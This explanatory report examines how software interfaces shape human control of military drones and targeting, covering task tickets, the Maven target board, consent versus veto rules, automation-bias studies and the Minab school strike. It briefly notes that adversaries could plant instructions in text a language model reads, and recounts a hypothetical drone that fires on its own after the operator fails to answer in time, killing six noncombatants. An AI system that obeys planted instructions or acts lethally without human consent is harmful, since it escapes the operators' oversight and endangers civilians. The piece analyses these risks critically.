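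### A shared task list in an Air Force experiment

The US Air Force Research Laboratory has tested a similar device with human operators. Its IMPACT project built a prototype control station that lets one person direct aircraft, ground vehicles and boats defending a base. The operator calls a "play", a ready-made plan for a common situation. One program then recommends a vehicle based on travel time, fuel and other factors, another plans a route that avoids no-fly zones, and a third warns the operator if the vehicle will be late.

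Later work added teammates, some human and some software. People can divide work by talking, but a software teammate needs the tasks in digital form. *Lessons Learned and Future Direction of a Teaming Interface* (Frost, Ruff and Behymer, 2022) describes the project's Task Manager, which showed each task's priority and completion status, and whether it belonged to the operator, a teammate or both. Opening a task brought up its age, its subtasks and the chat message that had prompted it, so the operator could compare the subtasks with the original request. Teammates could also trade subtasks.

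Twenty-four people used the interface in a simulated base defence, half with a human teammate and half with a software one. On a five-point scale, they rated it 4.46 for putting tasks in a sensible order, 4.42 for making the next steps clear and 4.38 for its overall look and feel. But they disliked having to open a task to find important details, including how much of it was finished. They also wanted to see more easily which plays belonged to which task and how the team had split the work. In response, the laboratory added progress bars, matching colours for tasks and plays, and a column for each teammate. As of 2022, it had not tested the new design.

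These scores show that people liked the Task Manager, but they don't show whether people made fewer mistakes with it, and Frost and colleagues report no comparison with operators who worked without it. The complaints are more informative. Even if a ticket contains everything the operator needs, someone managing twelve boats may not see a detail that takes an extra click to find.

### Mission Control in Ukraine

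Ukraine keeps digital mission records on a far larger scale, but people enter the information. In January 2026 the defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, ordered the launch of Mission Control, a system for drone units that runs inside DELTA, the country's battle-management software. Each crew enters the drone type, launch point, route and mission, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Mykhailo Fedorov signs order to launch Mission Control*. The mission may be reconnaissance, strike, minelaying, supply delivery or evacuation.

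The system made reporting faster by replacing two reports that took busy units several hours to complete, according to the Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *Two months since the launch of Mission Control within the DELTA ecosystem*. The results now appear within minutes on screens at every level from battalion to General Staff. According to the ministry's *Over 150,000 digital reports*, it also uses the records to coordinate drones with electronic warfare and air defence, and to decide what to buy.

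Crews entered about 196,000 mission results a month at the start of 2026 and more than 1.8 million in September, according to ministry figures in RBC-Ukraine's *Зростання в 9 разів*. The September figure works out at one result every 1.4 seconds. By 1 October the system held records of nearly 3.6 million reconnaissance missions and more than 3 million strike missions. Senior commanders can't read records at that rate, so they receive totals, comparisons and rankings.

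Livingstone (2026) reports in *Ukraine seeks god mode with new control app for drone war* that Mission Control automatically feeds data into a scheme in which drone units earn points for verified kills, and the highest-ranked units get new equipment first. Verification makes it harder to invent a kill, but a crew that follows a car for twenty minutes, decides that the passengers are civilians and flies home earns no points because it has no kill to verify.

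Fedorov was too hopeful when he said the data would speed up command decisions without "reliance on intuition". The system can compare drones, routes and crews because crews enter those details in a standard form, but the form may have no place for the knowledge that leads a commander to suspect a sector is quiet because the enemy is preparing something.

Other Ukrainian software is closer to a ticket that gives an order. *Ukraine's new Hryfon Zakhid runs the whole drone chain on one screen* (Mukhina, 2026) describes an app that lets one operator assign targets to drone crews from a tablet, without using the radio. A crew still receives the order and can query it. *Multi-drone control* (Ministry of Defence of Ukraine, 2026) describes supply drones that take more of their orders from software. The operator marks an area on a map, the system plans routes for the whole group, and the operator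 flies each drone by hand only in the final minutes.

These methods may soon spread beyond Ukraine. Germany is set to become the first NATO country to use DELTA, though without access to Ukraine's combat data (Mukhina, 2026, *Germany set to be first NATO country to use DELTA*).

### Turning a sentence into tickets

Filling in forms for many vehicles takes time. In January 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that works with technology companies, announced a $100 million prize challenge for software that turns speech, text or marks on a screen into tasks for many vehicles at once. Strachan's *Team Players* quotes Lieutenant General Frank Donovan, who wants people to command in plain language, "not by clicking through menus or programming behaviors". This goal dates back to at least 2015, when *Mission Command for Autonomous Systems (MCAS)*, by Martin, Korfiatis and Silva,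 described a project to let commanders task robots naturally without dedicated operators. The company Primordial Labs has already developed a voice interface for unmanned vehicles.

The Defense Innovation Unit gave this example of a command: "Shadow that vessel at twenty kilometers and avoid radar exposure." To translate it into Lattice's published form for shadowing, software would have to replace "that vessel" with the identification number of one contact and enter the distance as 20,000 metres. The form also has fields for speed, angle and expiry time, which the command doesn't specify, so the software must leave them blank or fill in assumed values.

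"Avoid radar exposure" has no field in the ticket. The software could put the phrase in the description, where people would see it but the vehicle's program might ignore it. It could also plan a route around known radars and send that as a separate task, ask the speaker what to do, or drop the phrase. The phrase is also ambiguous, though an experienced skipper would probably know what the speaker meant, or would ask. It could refer to the vessel's own radar or to every radar in the area, and the speaker hasn't said which part of the order takes priority if the only hidden position is 30 kilometres from the vessel.

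Strachan expects the software to resemble a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, and warns that such models tend to fill gaps with assumptions. An enemy might also slip instructions into the text a model reads. The models do not inherently understand international law or rules of engagement, so Strachan argues that people must state any delegated authority clearly, limit it and be able to take it back.

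A person filling in the shadowing form by hand can see that it has no field for the radar condition, but this gap is hidden from someone who speaks the whole sentence and gets the reply "tasks sent". The software could display the finished tickets, along with anything it failed to place, before sending them, but checking them also takes time. If one sentence produces twelve tickets and the operator spends five seconds on each, the check takes a minute.

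### Precision against intent

Whoever writes a ticket has to be specific, giving "200 metres" instead of "keep well back" and "track 31" instead of "that boat". If the operator and the commander later disagree about what the order said, they can check the ticket. After an accident, investigators can see who issued the order, which version the boat acknowledged and when its software reported each step. A ticket is clearly better than a half-heard radio call for tracing a decision back to a person, provided the author field names the person who actually gave the order.

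When an order is written as a ticket, the first thing lost is the reason for it. Boat 7's ticket contains only a contact, a speed, a distance and an expiry time. If someone fell off the motorboat, a sailor would understand that the job had changed, but Boat 7 would stay 200 metres away and report "executing".

A ticket can also give a task's priority as a number without the reason for it. The sample surveillance task in Anduril's *Create a task* has a search pattern, altitude limits, two types of sensor and a priority of 50. Scheduling software can rank this task against one with a priority of 40, but it cannot detect when the reason for the 50 no longer applies.

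Designers can add fields for some of this. Lattice's area-search form lets the author attach zones that the vehicle must stay inside or keep out of. A navy could write an investigation form with the instruction "stop if anyone is in the water", but the boat would then need software that can detect a person in the water. Lattice's registry also allows organisations to add new fields to an existing form, but programs written for the old form generally skip fields they don't recognise. Some of the fleet might therefore report "will comply" and ignore the new instruction, while the rest obeyed it.

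When the order is to send boat 7 to take a look, the ticket is useful enough to justify the information it leaves out. The operator can correct a poor order, and the missing reason rarely matters in the first minute. For a strike, the ticket leaves out the reason for the attack and the circumstances that should stop it, which a person needs to judge whether it is lawful. The commander's own words should therefore stay attached to the ticket, as the chat messages did in IMPACT. They won't help the boat, but an operator who reads them can notice when boat 7 is following its ticket in a way that defeats the purpose of the order.

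## Approving targets and actions from a queue

Before a headquarters can send out a strike ticket, somebody has to choose the target and approve the attack. Staffs increasingly do this on a target board, which displays proposed targets as cards that move through stages such as nomination, approval, execution and assessment. Office workers track projects on similar boards. In both settings, everyone can see which items are waiting and at what stage, but people also feel pressure to keep the cards moving.

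The best-known board belongs to the Maven Smart System, the Pentagon's main software for finding and striking targets. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* traces it to a 2017 project that used AI to go through drone video. Google worked on the project until its employees protested in 2018, and the data company Palantir took over. Maven had more than 20,000 users in May 2025. Palantir claims that number doubles every six months, which would mean about 80,000 users a year later.

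### From a yellow box to a strike

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, demonstrated Maven at a Palantir conference in March 2026. Flecto's *Multi-Domain AI* provides a transcript of the talk and describes the screens. Recognition software draws a box round a vehicle in a drone's video. With three clicks, a user turns the vehicle into a card on a board with columns headed "deliberate", "dynamic", "pending pairing", "paired", "in execution", "pending BDA" and "complete". Staff plan deliberate targets in advance, while dynamic ones turn up during the operation. Pairing matches a target with a weapon, and BDA is battle damage assessment.

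To pair a target with a vehicle or aircraft, the software ranks those available by time to target, distance, fuel, ammunition and how well their munitions suit the target. Users can change how much each factor counts. The top match in the demonstration was an armoured vehicle with a heavy machine gun, 4 minutes and 23 seconds from its target.

| Step | What the software does | What a person does |
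|---|---|---|
| Detection | Boxes and labels an object in a picture | Reviews the label and can correct it |
| Nomination | Creates the card | Clicks to put the object on the board |
| Strike options | Ranks the available weapons | Sets the weights and selects an option |
| Approval | Passes the card to an officer, if the unit has set it up that way | Approves or refuses |
| Execution | Sends the order and tracks its progress | Orders the strike and fires the weapon |
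| Assessment | Shows pictures from after the strike | Judges the damage |

The approval step varies most from one unit to another. Artificial Bureaucracy's *Kill Chain*, an essay drawing on public demonstrations and training material, says Maven sends a finished target package either to an officer for approval or straight to execution, depending on who is using it. None of the seven columns is headed "approved", and Stanley's talk didn't cover who approves a strike or how long they have to decide. Palantir says that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people remain responsible for selecting and approving targets, according to The Business Standard's *Pentagon to adopt Palantir AI as core US military system*.

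Even when an officer makes every choice, the list influences what they choose. An officer picking from a ranked list of weapons compares ways to strike, and the list doesn't include watching the building for another hour. None of the five ranking factors in the demonstration concerns people near the target, although CSIS lists civilian populations among the information Maven brings into the same interface. On the harbour patrol, a list that ranked boats 7, 6 and 8 by how soon each could fire on the motorboat would leave out the option of hailing it a second time.

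Assessing the strike is the last step, but an important one. The demonstration's final screen listed the target as destroyed and collateral damage as none, each with more than 95% confidence. Someone assessing a strike from aerial pictures alone can see a burnt-out truck but may not learn who was driving it. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, told O'Connor (*How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI*, 2026) that the biggest risk, whoever made the decision, is "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards".

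### Once somebody has said yes

Software can do nearly everything that follows an approval. In May 2026, Palantir representatives told Rozouvan, who wrote *Special Report* for the defence publisher Janes, that a person can approve a target and leave the system to connect the sensor to the weapon. In trials, a soldier on the ground approved targets and passed them on by phone or tablet. In another example, the software sent a message over Link 16, a military data network, to an aircraft's fire-control computer, so the pilot only had to confirm the engagement by releasing the missile. Polly Scully, who leads Palantir's British defence business, said a human stays in the loop and each military decides how much to automate within the law.

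When a soldier approves a target and a pilot then releases the missile, their two approvals can be a weaker safeguard than one careful approval if each assumes that the other has checked. The soldier may have seen the target but not know which weapon is coming or who is standing behind a nearby wall. The pilot may have seen only a position that is ready to fire on.

Fast transmission also removes the pauses in which someone else might object. Artificial Bureaucracy argues that these pauses were useful, and cites a study by Lieutenant Colonel John Fyfe of the American-led air operations centre during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. British officers led some of the shifts and rechecked the risks before approving a strike. Their shifts had no friendly-fire incidents and no significant collateral damage. The British officers also worked under tighter rules of engagement, so their slower pace may not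 explain the whole difference.

A slow process can also fail. In 1999, American analysts tried to locate a Yugoslav supply office using three outdated maps, and NATO instead bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, 440 metres away. The target went through several reviews, but each relied on the one before. An analyst telephoned headquarters with doubts on the night of the bombing but couldn't name a specific concern about collateral damage, and the strike went ahead.

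### When silence means no, and when it means yes

At level 5 on Sheridan and Verplank's scale, the system acts only if the operator approves, while at level 6 it acts unless the operator vetoes the action. An alert operator with plenty of time gets the same result from both rules. If the operator doesn't respond because they are busy, unsure or out of contact, a level 5 system does nothing and a level 6 system goes ahead.

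Lena Trabucco's article for the Modern War Institute at West Point opens with a hypothetical case. A Reaper drone detects a vehicle carrying enemy forces in a remote place and predicts that the vehicle will enter a residential area in 15 seconds. The drone sends its operators a request to authorise a strike. With three seconds left, the operator is still deliberating. With one second left, the drone fires without a response and kills six noncombatants.

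If the drone in the story had needed the operator's consent to fire, the vehicle would have driven on and the six people would have lived. The drone follows a veto rule, but its message is a request for authorisation, which suggests consent. An operator who reads it that way has good reason to keep thinking, because not answering seems safe. If the message had been a countdown to firing, the operator could have stopped the drone and thought afterwards. The worst arrangement is therefore a veto rule with a display that looks like a request for consent.

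Trabucco wants the argument to go beyond the operator, because a campaign planner had authorised the drone to strike in remote areas and developers had set the limits of its behaviour. She is right that their decisions determined much of the outcome. She also argues that requiring a person to authorise each attack gives up the speed that makes autonomy attractive. In her own example, however, waiting would only have let an enemy vehicle reach an area where it was harder to attack. The drone might still have followed it there, but nobody could take back the missile once it was fired.

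Defence against a mass attack is the strongest case for letting a machine act without human approval. Ukraine's Octopus interceptor destroys incoming Russian drones without a person approving each shot. Its targets have nobody aboard, and a delay of seconds can be fatal. The Cipher Brief's *Human vs. Machine* argues that waiting for approvals during a mass attack could kill more soldiers and civilians than it saved.

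Letting a system fire unless an operator vetoes it is riskier when crewed aircraft share the sky. In 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, has used these accidents to criticise veto rules in systems like the Patriot, whose operators had poor displays, too little training and only seconds to overrule the computer.

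On the harbour patrol, the two rules produce different results when several proposals arrive together. Suppose three contacts appear at once, each 3,000 metres from the line, and the software proposes sending a boat to each. The operator needs 15 seconds to open and judge each picture. With a 20-second veto, the operator has judged only one contact when the boats leave for the other two, and nobody has opened the third contact's picture. Under consent, the second boat leaves at 30 seconds and the third at 45, by which time the third contact has come 450 metres closer.

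That delay is acceptable because the contact still needs 255 seconds to reach the line. It also gives the operator time to see from the first picture or two that the contacts are empty decoys, before the patrol has three gaps. If the contacts were much faster, a veto rule for sending boats would make sense, since the operator can call a boat back. Firing the gun should still require the operator's consent at any contact speed that leaves time to answer.

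### One target every 86 seconds

The war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. According to CSIS, the United States used Maven to help strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, ten times as many as it could have managed before. O'Connor reports 13,000 targets after a month. Al-Monitor (2026) cites CSIS's finding that the campaign had settled at 300 to 500 targets a day after three weeks, and notes that the Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance.

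A day has 86,400 seconds, so 1,000 targets works out at one every 86 seconds. That is the pace of the whole campaign, and people can review many targets at the same time. If 20 reviewers each worked 12 hours, they would have 14,400 minutes between them, or 14.4 minutes for each target. Other assumptions change the answer a great deal:

| Assumption for 1,000 targets | Time for each review |
|---|---|
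| 20 reviewers, 12 hours each | 14.4 minutes |
| The same, but two people review every target | 7.2 minutes |
| The same 20, but staff had fully approved half the targets before the war | 28.8 minutes for the rest |
| 100 reviewers, 12 hours each | 72 minutes |

The Pentagon has not published how many reviewers there were, how many people checked each target or how many targets were ready before the war. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that officials had developed targets in Iran over several years and had reportedly added hundreds of locations to the lists of potential targets in the last weeks. A building added in a hurry needs far more review than a long-studied air base, which may need only a final look. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment told O'Connor that the time for reviewing intelligence is "exceedingly small". That may well be true, but the 86-second figure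 doesn't prove it.

The other famous figure comes from the Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024, in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used about 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The Stack's *Palantir says AI means Pentagon can use 20 people instead of 2000* reports that Palantir repeated the comparison to investors. Neither CSIS nor The Stack gives an error rate for either group.

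The 2003 campaign is also a doubtful standard for accuracy. Marc Garlasco, then the Pentagon's chief of high-value targeting, recommended 50 strikes on Iraqi leaders. According to Artificial Bureaucracy, the bombs were precise, but none of the strikes killed its intended target.

The Stack also quotes the researcher Emelia Probasco on the Army's prewar goal for units to make 1,000 "high-quality decisions" an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. At that rate, twenty people sharing the work would have 72 seconds for each decision. No evidence shows that staff worked that fast in Iran. In Ukraine, the Avengers system can identify up to 12,000 enemy assets a week, about one every 50 seconds, and people must still validate them before anyone fires. The Cipher Brief warns that exhausted staff may approve recommendations they can't properly examine.

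### The case for saving time

Maven's supporters argue that the older process left people hardly any time to think. Analysts collected data from separate systems, some of it on printouts from terminals in different places. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who first directed Project Maven, said in March 2026 that staff spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. Much of the data went unseen. An executive at the satellite company Maxar told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to look through one day of its pictures. Software that picks out the right ten minutes of footage could save lives by helping analysts spot a family in a courtyard they would otherwise have missed.

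CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without any loss of rigour or judgment, but its supporting figures cover speed and staffing, which don't measure judgment. Cukor's rough percentages allow a test of the argument. Suppose each target used to take 100 minutes of staff time, including three for analysis. If the same staff now handle ten times as many targets, each target gets ten minutes. Even if gathering data takes half of that, five minutes remain for analysis, two more than before.

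If 20 people instead replace 2,000 and handle the same number of targets, each target gets one minute of staff time. Even if software gathers all the data, analysis time per target falls from three minutes to one. The tools can give people more time to think, but a commander can just as easily use the time saved to handle more targets or reduce staff.

### What people do with a recommendation

Extra time to consider a decision helps only if people use it to look for mistakes. In a 2004 review of the evidence on automation bias, Cummings described how people stop looking for contradictory information once a computer has offered a solution, and warned that time pressure can make this worse.

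Ruff, Narayanan and Draper (2002) compared manual control, approval by consent and action unless vetoed. Twelve people used all three to supervise one, two or four simulated aircraft searching for targets. The software's advice was always right for one group and right 95% of the time for the other, and participants weren't told which they had. They performed clearly better with approval by consent than with either alternative. The effects of consent on workload, trust and situation awareness (knowing what is happening, what it means and what is likely to come next) depended on the other conditions. With only twelve participants and at most four aircraft, the study can't show how one person would cope with twelve boats.

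Requiring human approval is not a safeguard if people approve bad recommendations. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook et al., 2024) describes two experiments in which 135 and 423 people acted as drone operators. Participants saw eight pictures, each for less than a second, with symbols marking enemies and civilians. One picture then reappeared without its symbol, and they had to identify it from memory and decide whether to fire. A robot then agreed or disagreed at random. When it disagreed, participants reversed their identification in 58% of cases in the first experiment and 67% in the second. Their accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%, the same as guessing.

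The participants knew that the robot could be wrong, but they could check its advice only against a fading memory, and people in that position often defer to anyone who sounds sure. The harbour operator, by contrast, can reopen the picture of the motorboat. The experiment is therefore much closer to the situation of a reviewer who has no time to look again than to that of one who has 14 minutes.

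Horowitz and Kahn (2024), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, found that people differ in how much they defer. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft with advice from a person or an AI. Those with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. People who knew a little relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. People's answers also depended on how competent the adviser was said to be. If the pattern holds for soldiers, a short introductory course could make an operator more trusting without making them better at spotting errors. However, the study measured what people already knew and didn't train anyone, so it can't show what a course would do.

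The effort of refusing a suggestion also affects whether people accept it. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck et al., 2025), 2,784 people checked AI suggestions in an annotation task. Those who had to correct the errors they flagged were more likely to accept wrong suggestions. A target board likewise makes refusing harder than approving if approval takes one click and refusal requires a written reason.

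Most of these participants were members of the public, who had no military training and would never have to answer for a death. Professionals also follow bad advice, even though knowing their equipment and facing real consequences should make them more careful. When Mosier and colleagues tested 25 airline pilots in a simulator in 1998, every pilot who dealt with a false engine-fire message shut down the engine, although the other instruments showed no sign of fire.

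Mistakes may also be much rarer on real duty than in the laboratory, which would make them harder to catch. In Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching pictures for hidden objects missed 7% of the objects when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. An officer who has seen 300 sound targets in a row is badly prepared to notice that the next one is a mistake. The percentages from these experiments don't transfer to a military headquarters, but officers there very probably also tend to accept plausible recommendations.

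### The school in Minab

On the first day of the Iran war, American forces struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. O'Connor puts the toll at 156 civilians, including 120 children. Woodcock and Dorsey (2026), in *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, put it at 157 or more, and *Artificial Bureaucracy* puts it at 175 to 180. By late November the Pentagon had not released its inquiry's findings, so accounts of the causes depend on officials speaking to reporters.

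The school building had once belonged to a neighbouring military base. The New York Times (2026) reports that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016, and that satellite pictures showed new public entrances, a sports field and walls painted blue and pink. The Defense Intelligence Agency's target data still labelled the school a military target when Central Command, the headquarters running the war, received it. An intelligence analyst had noticed the changes in 2019, but according to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, the analyst's note went into a system not connected to the main military intelligence database.

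Much of the early coverage was about whether Claude, Anthropic's language model, had picked the school. The Decoder describes Claude as part of Maven and says it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Artificial Bureaucracy disputes this, saying that older recognition and data-fusion software finds the targets, while language models summarise documents and answer questions. Neither kind of software was needed to make the mistake over the school, because a database entry that was years out of date already listed it as a military site.

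Former officials and others familiar with the campaign blamed the people who compile target lists before a war, according to Albergotti's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (2026). EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) cites a Bloomberg report that Maven had recommended the site. David Petraeus, a retired general, thinks a person made the final decision. All three accounts can be right, since people may have left an old entry in the database, the software may have recommended it, and another person may have approved it.

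IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) reports that the unreleased Pentagon review names outdated intelligence, cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm, and reliance on Maven as causes. 凤凰网 reports that some people at Central Command expected Maven to flag old or inconsistent information about a target. A Palantir spokesperson replied that the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in intelligence.

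If both statements are accurate, some staff were relying on a check that the supplier did not consider its job. More time for each target would not have solved that. A reviewer with 14 minutes could have opened a recent satellite picture and seen the sports field, but had little reason to if they believed the software had already looked for such changes. Woodcock and Dorsey say that asking only whether an AI system misidentified the school is too narrow, and the reported facts support them.

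Software could in principle have detected the conflict between the old label and the newer pictures. Lewis told O'Connor that militaries rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, and so don't get them. The Pentagon has not disclosed whether the people who approved the strike could see how old the entry was.

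## Activity feeds and the limits of a supervisor's attention

After sending or approving an order, the operator has to find out what became of it. A command interface can report this in an activity feed, a running list of events and status changes from units and software. Here are ten seconds of a feed from the harbour patrol, around the time boat 7 hails the motorboat:

| Time | Source | Entry |
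|---|---|---|
| 88 s | Boat 4 | Battery at 60% |
| 90 s | Boat 7 | Hailing track 31 |
| 91 s | Boat 6 | Radar offline |
| 95 s | Boat 7 | Investigate task done |
| 97 s | Boat 11 | Turned onto next patrol leg |

The radar entry matters most because boat 7 has left its station and its neighbour, boat 6, can no longer cover the gap. But the entry looks like the other four, and newer ones soon push it down the list.

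A map would show where all twelve boats are, but boat 6's icon might look the same whether or not its radar works. An alarm interrupts the operator when something a designer marked as urgent happens, whereas the operator has to check a feed. An after-action log holds the same events for investigators, who can spend days searching it. Problems start when designers expect a feed to work as an alarm and assume that the operator knows boat 6's radar has failed because the entry appeared on the screen.

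### What a heartbeat proves

Programmers who build an operator's display on Lattice can subscribe to a stream of events about tasks. According to Anduril, the stream has two main types of event. Task events mark new tasks and status changes, such as from "sent" to "executing". Heartbeats arrive every 30 seconds by default and confirm that the connection is active.

Each unit receives its tasks over a separate stream with its own heartbeat, and this is the connection that can drop silently. Anduril tells programmers that the heartbeats contain only a timestamp, so they give no information about the boat or its task.

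The two streams can fail separately. The operator's screen may still receive a heartbeat every 30 seconds when boat 7 has been cut off for five minutes, because that heartbeat tests only the link between the screen and Lattice.

If boat 7's connection drops just after a heartbeat, its software cannot detect a missed heartbeat until the next one is due 30 seconds later. At 15 metres per second, the boat travels 450 metres in that time, and any new order sent to it may not arrive. Programmers can shorten the interval to one second, or 15 metres of travel, but this adds traffic to a radio link that may already be weak.

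A live connection can also carry a wrong report. Anduril's sample program for a drone sends an update every five seconds with the connection marked "online" and the drone marked "healthy". Both words are fixed values in the code, so the program would send them even if the engine had failed. A real program should read the vehicle's sensors, but the operator sees the same status either way. The sample also sets each update to expire after a minute. If boat 7's program crashed under that setting, its last reported position could still count as current when the boat was 900 metres away.

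| What the operator sees | What it establishes | What may still be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A recent heartbeat | The screen can reach the task service | The boat may be out of contact |
| A position five seconds old | Some program sent a position for the boat | The position may be false, for example because of jamming |
| "Executing" | The boat's software reported a start | The boat may be following the wrong vessel |

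The stream's settings also determine which tasks appear. By default, a new stream includes tasks that already exist, but a programmer can exclude them. If they are excluded and the operator's display restarts at 60 seconds, boat 7's order from 25 seconds will be missing from the feed, even though the boat is still carrying it out. Programmers can also filter the stream by type of task, which keeps it short but could hide the tasks of an ally's boats if those boats use different forms.

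### From events to understanding

In 1995 Mica Endsley, an American human-factors engineer, divided situation awareness into three levels: perception, understanding and projection. On the harbour patrol, an operator at the first level notices that boat 7 is away and that boat 6's radar is off. At the second level, the operator realises that this leaves a stretch of water unwatched. At the third, the operator works out that boat 7 needs a minute to return, so any vessel within 600 metres of the gap could reach it first if it travels at the motorboat's speed.

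A feed helps most with the first level, because each entry describes one past event involving one unit. To understand the gap, the operator must connect an entry about boat 7 with one about boat 6 that may be dozens of lines away. The operator also needs a distance and a speed to project what will happen next, and the feed includes neither.

In their thesis *Unmanned Tactical Autonomous Control and Collaboration (UTACC) Human Machine Communication*, US Marine officers Fout and Ploski (2018) ask that an interface between Marines and robots let people see what the robot is doing (observability), tell what it will do next (predictability) and change what it will do (directability). An activity feed provides the first of these qualities some of the time.

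Working operators described much the same shortfall in 2012. Cook and Smallman (2013), in *Human-Centered Command and Control of Future Autonomous Systems*, report interviews with 27 experts on unmanned systems, 22 of whom had operated the vehicles themselves. The operators' alerts came without priorities or context, although the system often held the information needed to interpret them. For example, pilots of the Reaper drone received an alert that the aircraft was "not close to assigned altitude". This could mean that the aircraft was in a flight mode that temporarily ignored altitude to hold speed, and would correct itself. But the same alert could also mean that the speed lever on the ground wasn't fully forward, which the aircraft would not correct. The pilot had to check several other displays to find out which it was.

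Operators had found their own remedies, and one expert said it felt as if 90% of training went on "developing and teaching work-arounds". Some operators wrote starting values on the screen with a dry-erase marker so they could see how far a reading had drifted. Seeing the trend lets an operator act before a reading crosses its limit and sets off an alert. Cook and Smallman call this proactive monitoring and recommend displays that support it. They also warn that supervising more vehicles will produce more alerts, which could push operators back into reacting to them one after another.

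Eight of the experts, who trained drone crews for the US Air Force, discussed how much an anomaly detector should show. They wanted to see the type and severity of a problem immediately, but were willing to click for details such as its exact duration. The systems they discussed mostly didn't exist yet, so their opinions are better evidence of what was wrong with the old displays than of what would work on new ones.

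### Watching when nothing happens

Most nights no motorboat approaches the harbour, so the operator has to notice a rare event among hours of routine entries. People are bad at this. In 1948 the British psychologist Norman Mackworth published experiments prompted by wartime radar operators who missed submarines. His participants watched a pointer jump round a blank clock face once a second for two hours and reported the occasional double jump. They missed about 15% of these in the first half-hour and more than a quarter in each half-hour after that.

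Watching Mackworth's clock was duller than most real jobs, but similar problems appear in simulations of drone control. In 2013 Mary Cummings, the engineer who criticised the Patriot's veto rules, and three colleagues had people supervise several unmanned vehicles for four hours. The software needed their input only once every 10, 20 or 30 minutes. Participants were distracted for almost half the session on average.

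Four of the five best performers were distracted for more than a third of the time. The second-best kept switching between the screen and other things, but looked back often enough to help when needed. This suggests that an employer shouldn't judge operators by how steadily they watch the feed. Regular checks may work better, provided that a more noticeable alert reports the failures that can't wait for the next check. With boat 6's radar out, for example, an operator who looks at the feed every five minutes would respond far too late.

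### Displays that give reasons and forecasts

Software can do some of the connecting and projecting for the operator. Instead of "Proposed: boat 7", the feed could read "Proposed: boat 7. Nearest boat, arrives in one minute. Leaves a gap for about two minutes." The operator can then see why the software proposed boat 7, and has the predicted gap as a reason to refuse.

Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested displays of this kind in 2016. Thirty people directed unmanned vehicles with the help of a software agent that offered a preferred plan and a backup. The backup was the better plan in three out of every eight decisions. One version of the display showed only the basic plans, a second added the agent's reasons, and a third also showed how uncertain the agent was about the outcome. Participants were better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones when they had the extra information.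 They didn't take longer, and their workload didn't measurably rise.

Participants in that experiment judged one pair of plans at a time. An operator with twelve boats may have several proposals waiting, each with its own reasons, and in the Army's convoy simulations, unnecessary explanation made performance worse. The reasons also come from the same software as the recommendation, so if that software has no record that boat 6's radar is off, its forecast will understate the gap.

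The German Aerospace Center has tried to limit how much explanation is on the screen at any moment. *Human System Integration in Future AI-Supported MUM-T Mission Management* (Thomas-Friedrich, Ernst and Friedrich, 2026) describes a mock-up for a fighter pilot who directs several drones. While the mission goes to plan, the middle of the display shows progress in white and grey bars and icons. A bar or icon turns yellow or red when something such as timing or risk passes a set limit. If the software works out new plans, the pilot sees them side by side and can click for details.

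German air force pilots who reviewed the mock-up in a workshop liked the layout but thought it gave too much detail about risk. They wanted a map-like picture of who was doing what instead of a written schedule. A workshop can uncover such complaints, but it can't show whether the layout would help pilots notice a bad plan sooner. The colours also depend on the limits somebody chose, as the MIT arm depended on its resistance threshold. A mission can go wrong in a way that no bar measures while the display stays white and grey.

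### A record of the users as well as the units

Besides tracking boats and software, a commander may need to know what people did at the interface, such as who relabelled a contact or opened a file. The US Army found that one of its most important new systems could not show what its users had done.

The Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2) system connects soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril was building a prototype with Palantir, Microsoft and others under a $100 million contract. On 5 September 2025, Gabriele Chiulli, an Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, signed a memo that called it "very high risk". According to BNN Bloomberg's *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (2025), the memo said, "We cannot control who sees what, we cannot see what users are doing". It also said the Army couldn't verify that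 the software was secure. Any authorised user could reach all applications and data, whatever their clearance, and the system didn't log what they did.

The memo was mainly a warning about spies and intruders, but missing logs also weaken control. If someone on the harbour patrol quietly changes the motorboat's label to "hostile" and the system doesn't log the change, the operator sees the new label and an investigator later has no record of who changed it. The memo doesn't show that orders in NGC2 lacked an author, since a ticket can name its author even when the system keeps no record of who read it or altered the information it was based on.

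Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the problems during normal development. Palantir said nobody had found vulnerabilities in its platform. Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the memo was part of a process for sorting and reducing security risks. Collins (2025) reports that the Army considered the risks resolved by early October. These replies are plausible, since an early prototype often lacks features that a finished system needs, but soldiers had already used this one to fire live artillery in an exercise.

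The Army has since expanded the programme. In June 2026 it chose Anduril to lead the system's common data layer, which uses Lattice, according to Breaking Defense (2026). An Army official says in Axios' *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future* (2026) that by August every application was going through code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before use. Such scans address the complaint about unverified software but can't replace a log of user actions, which the Army would have to build and check separately.

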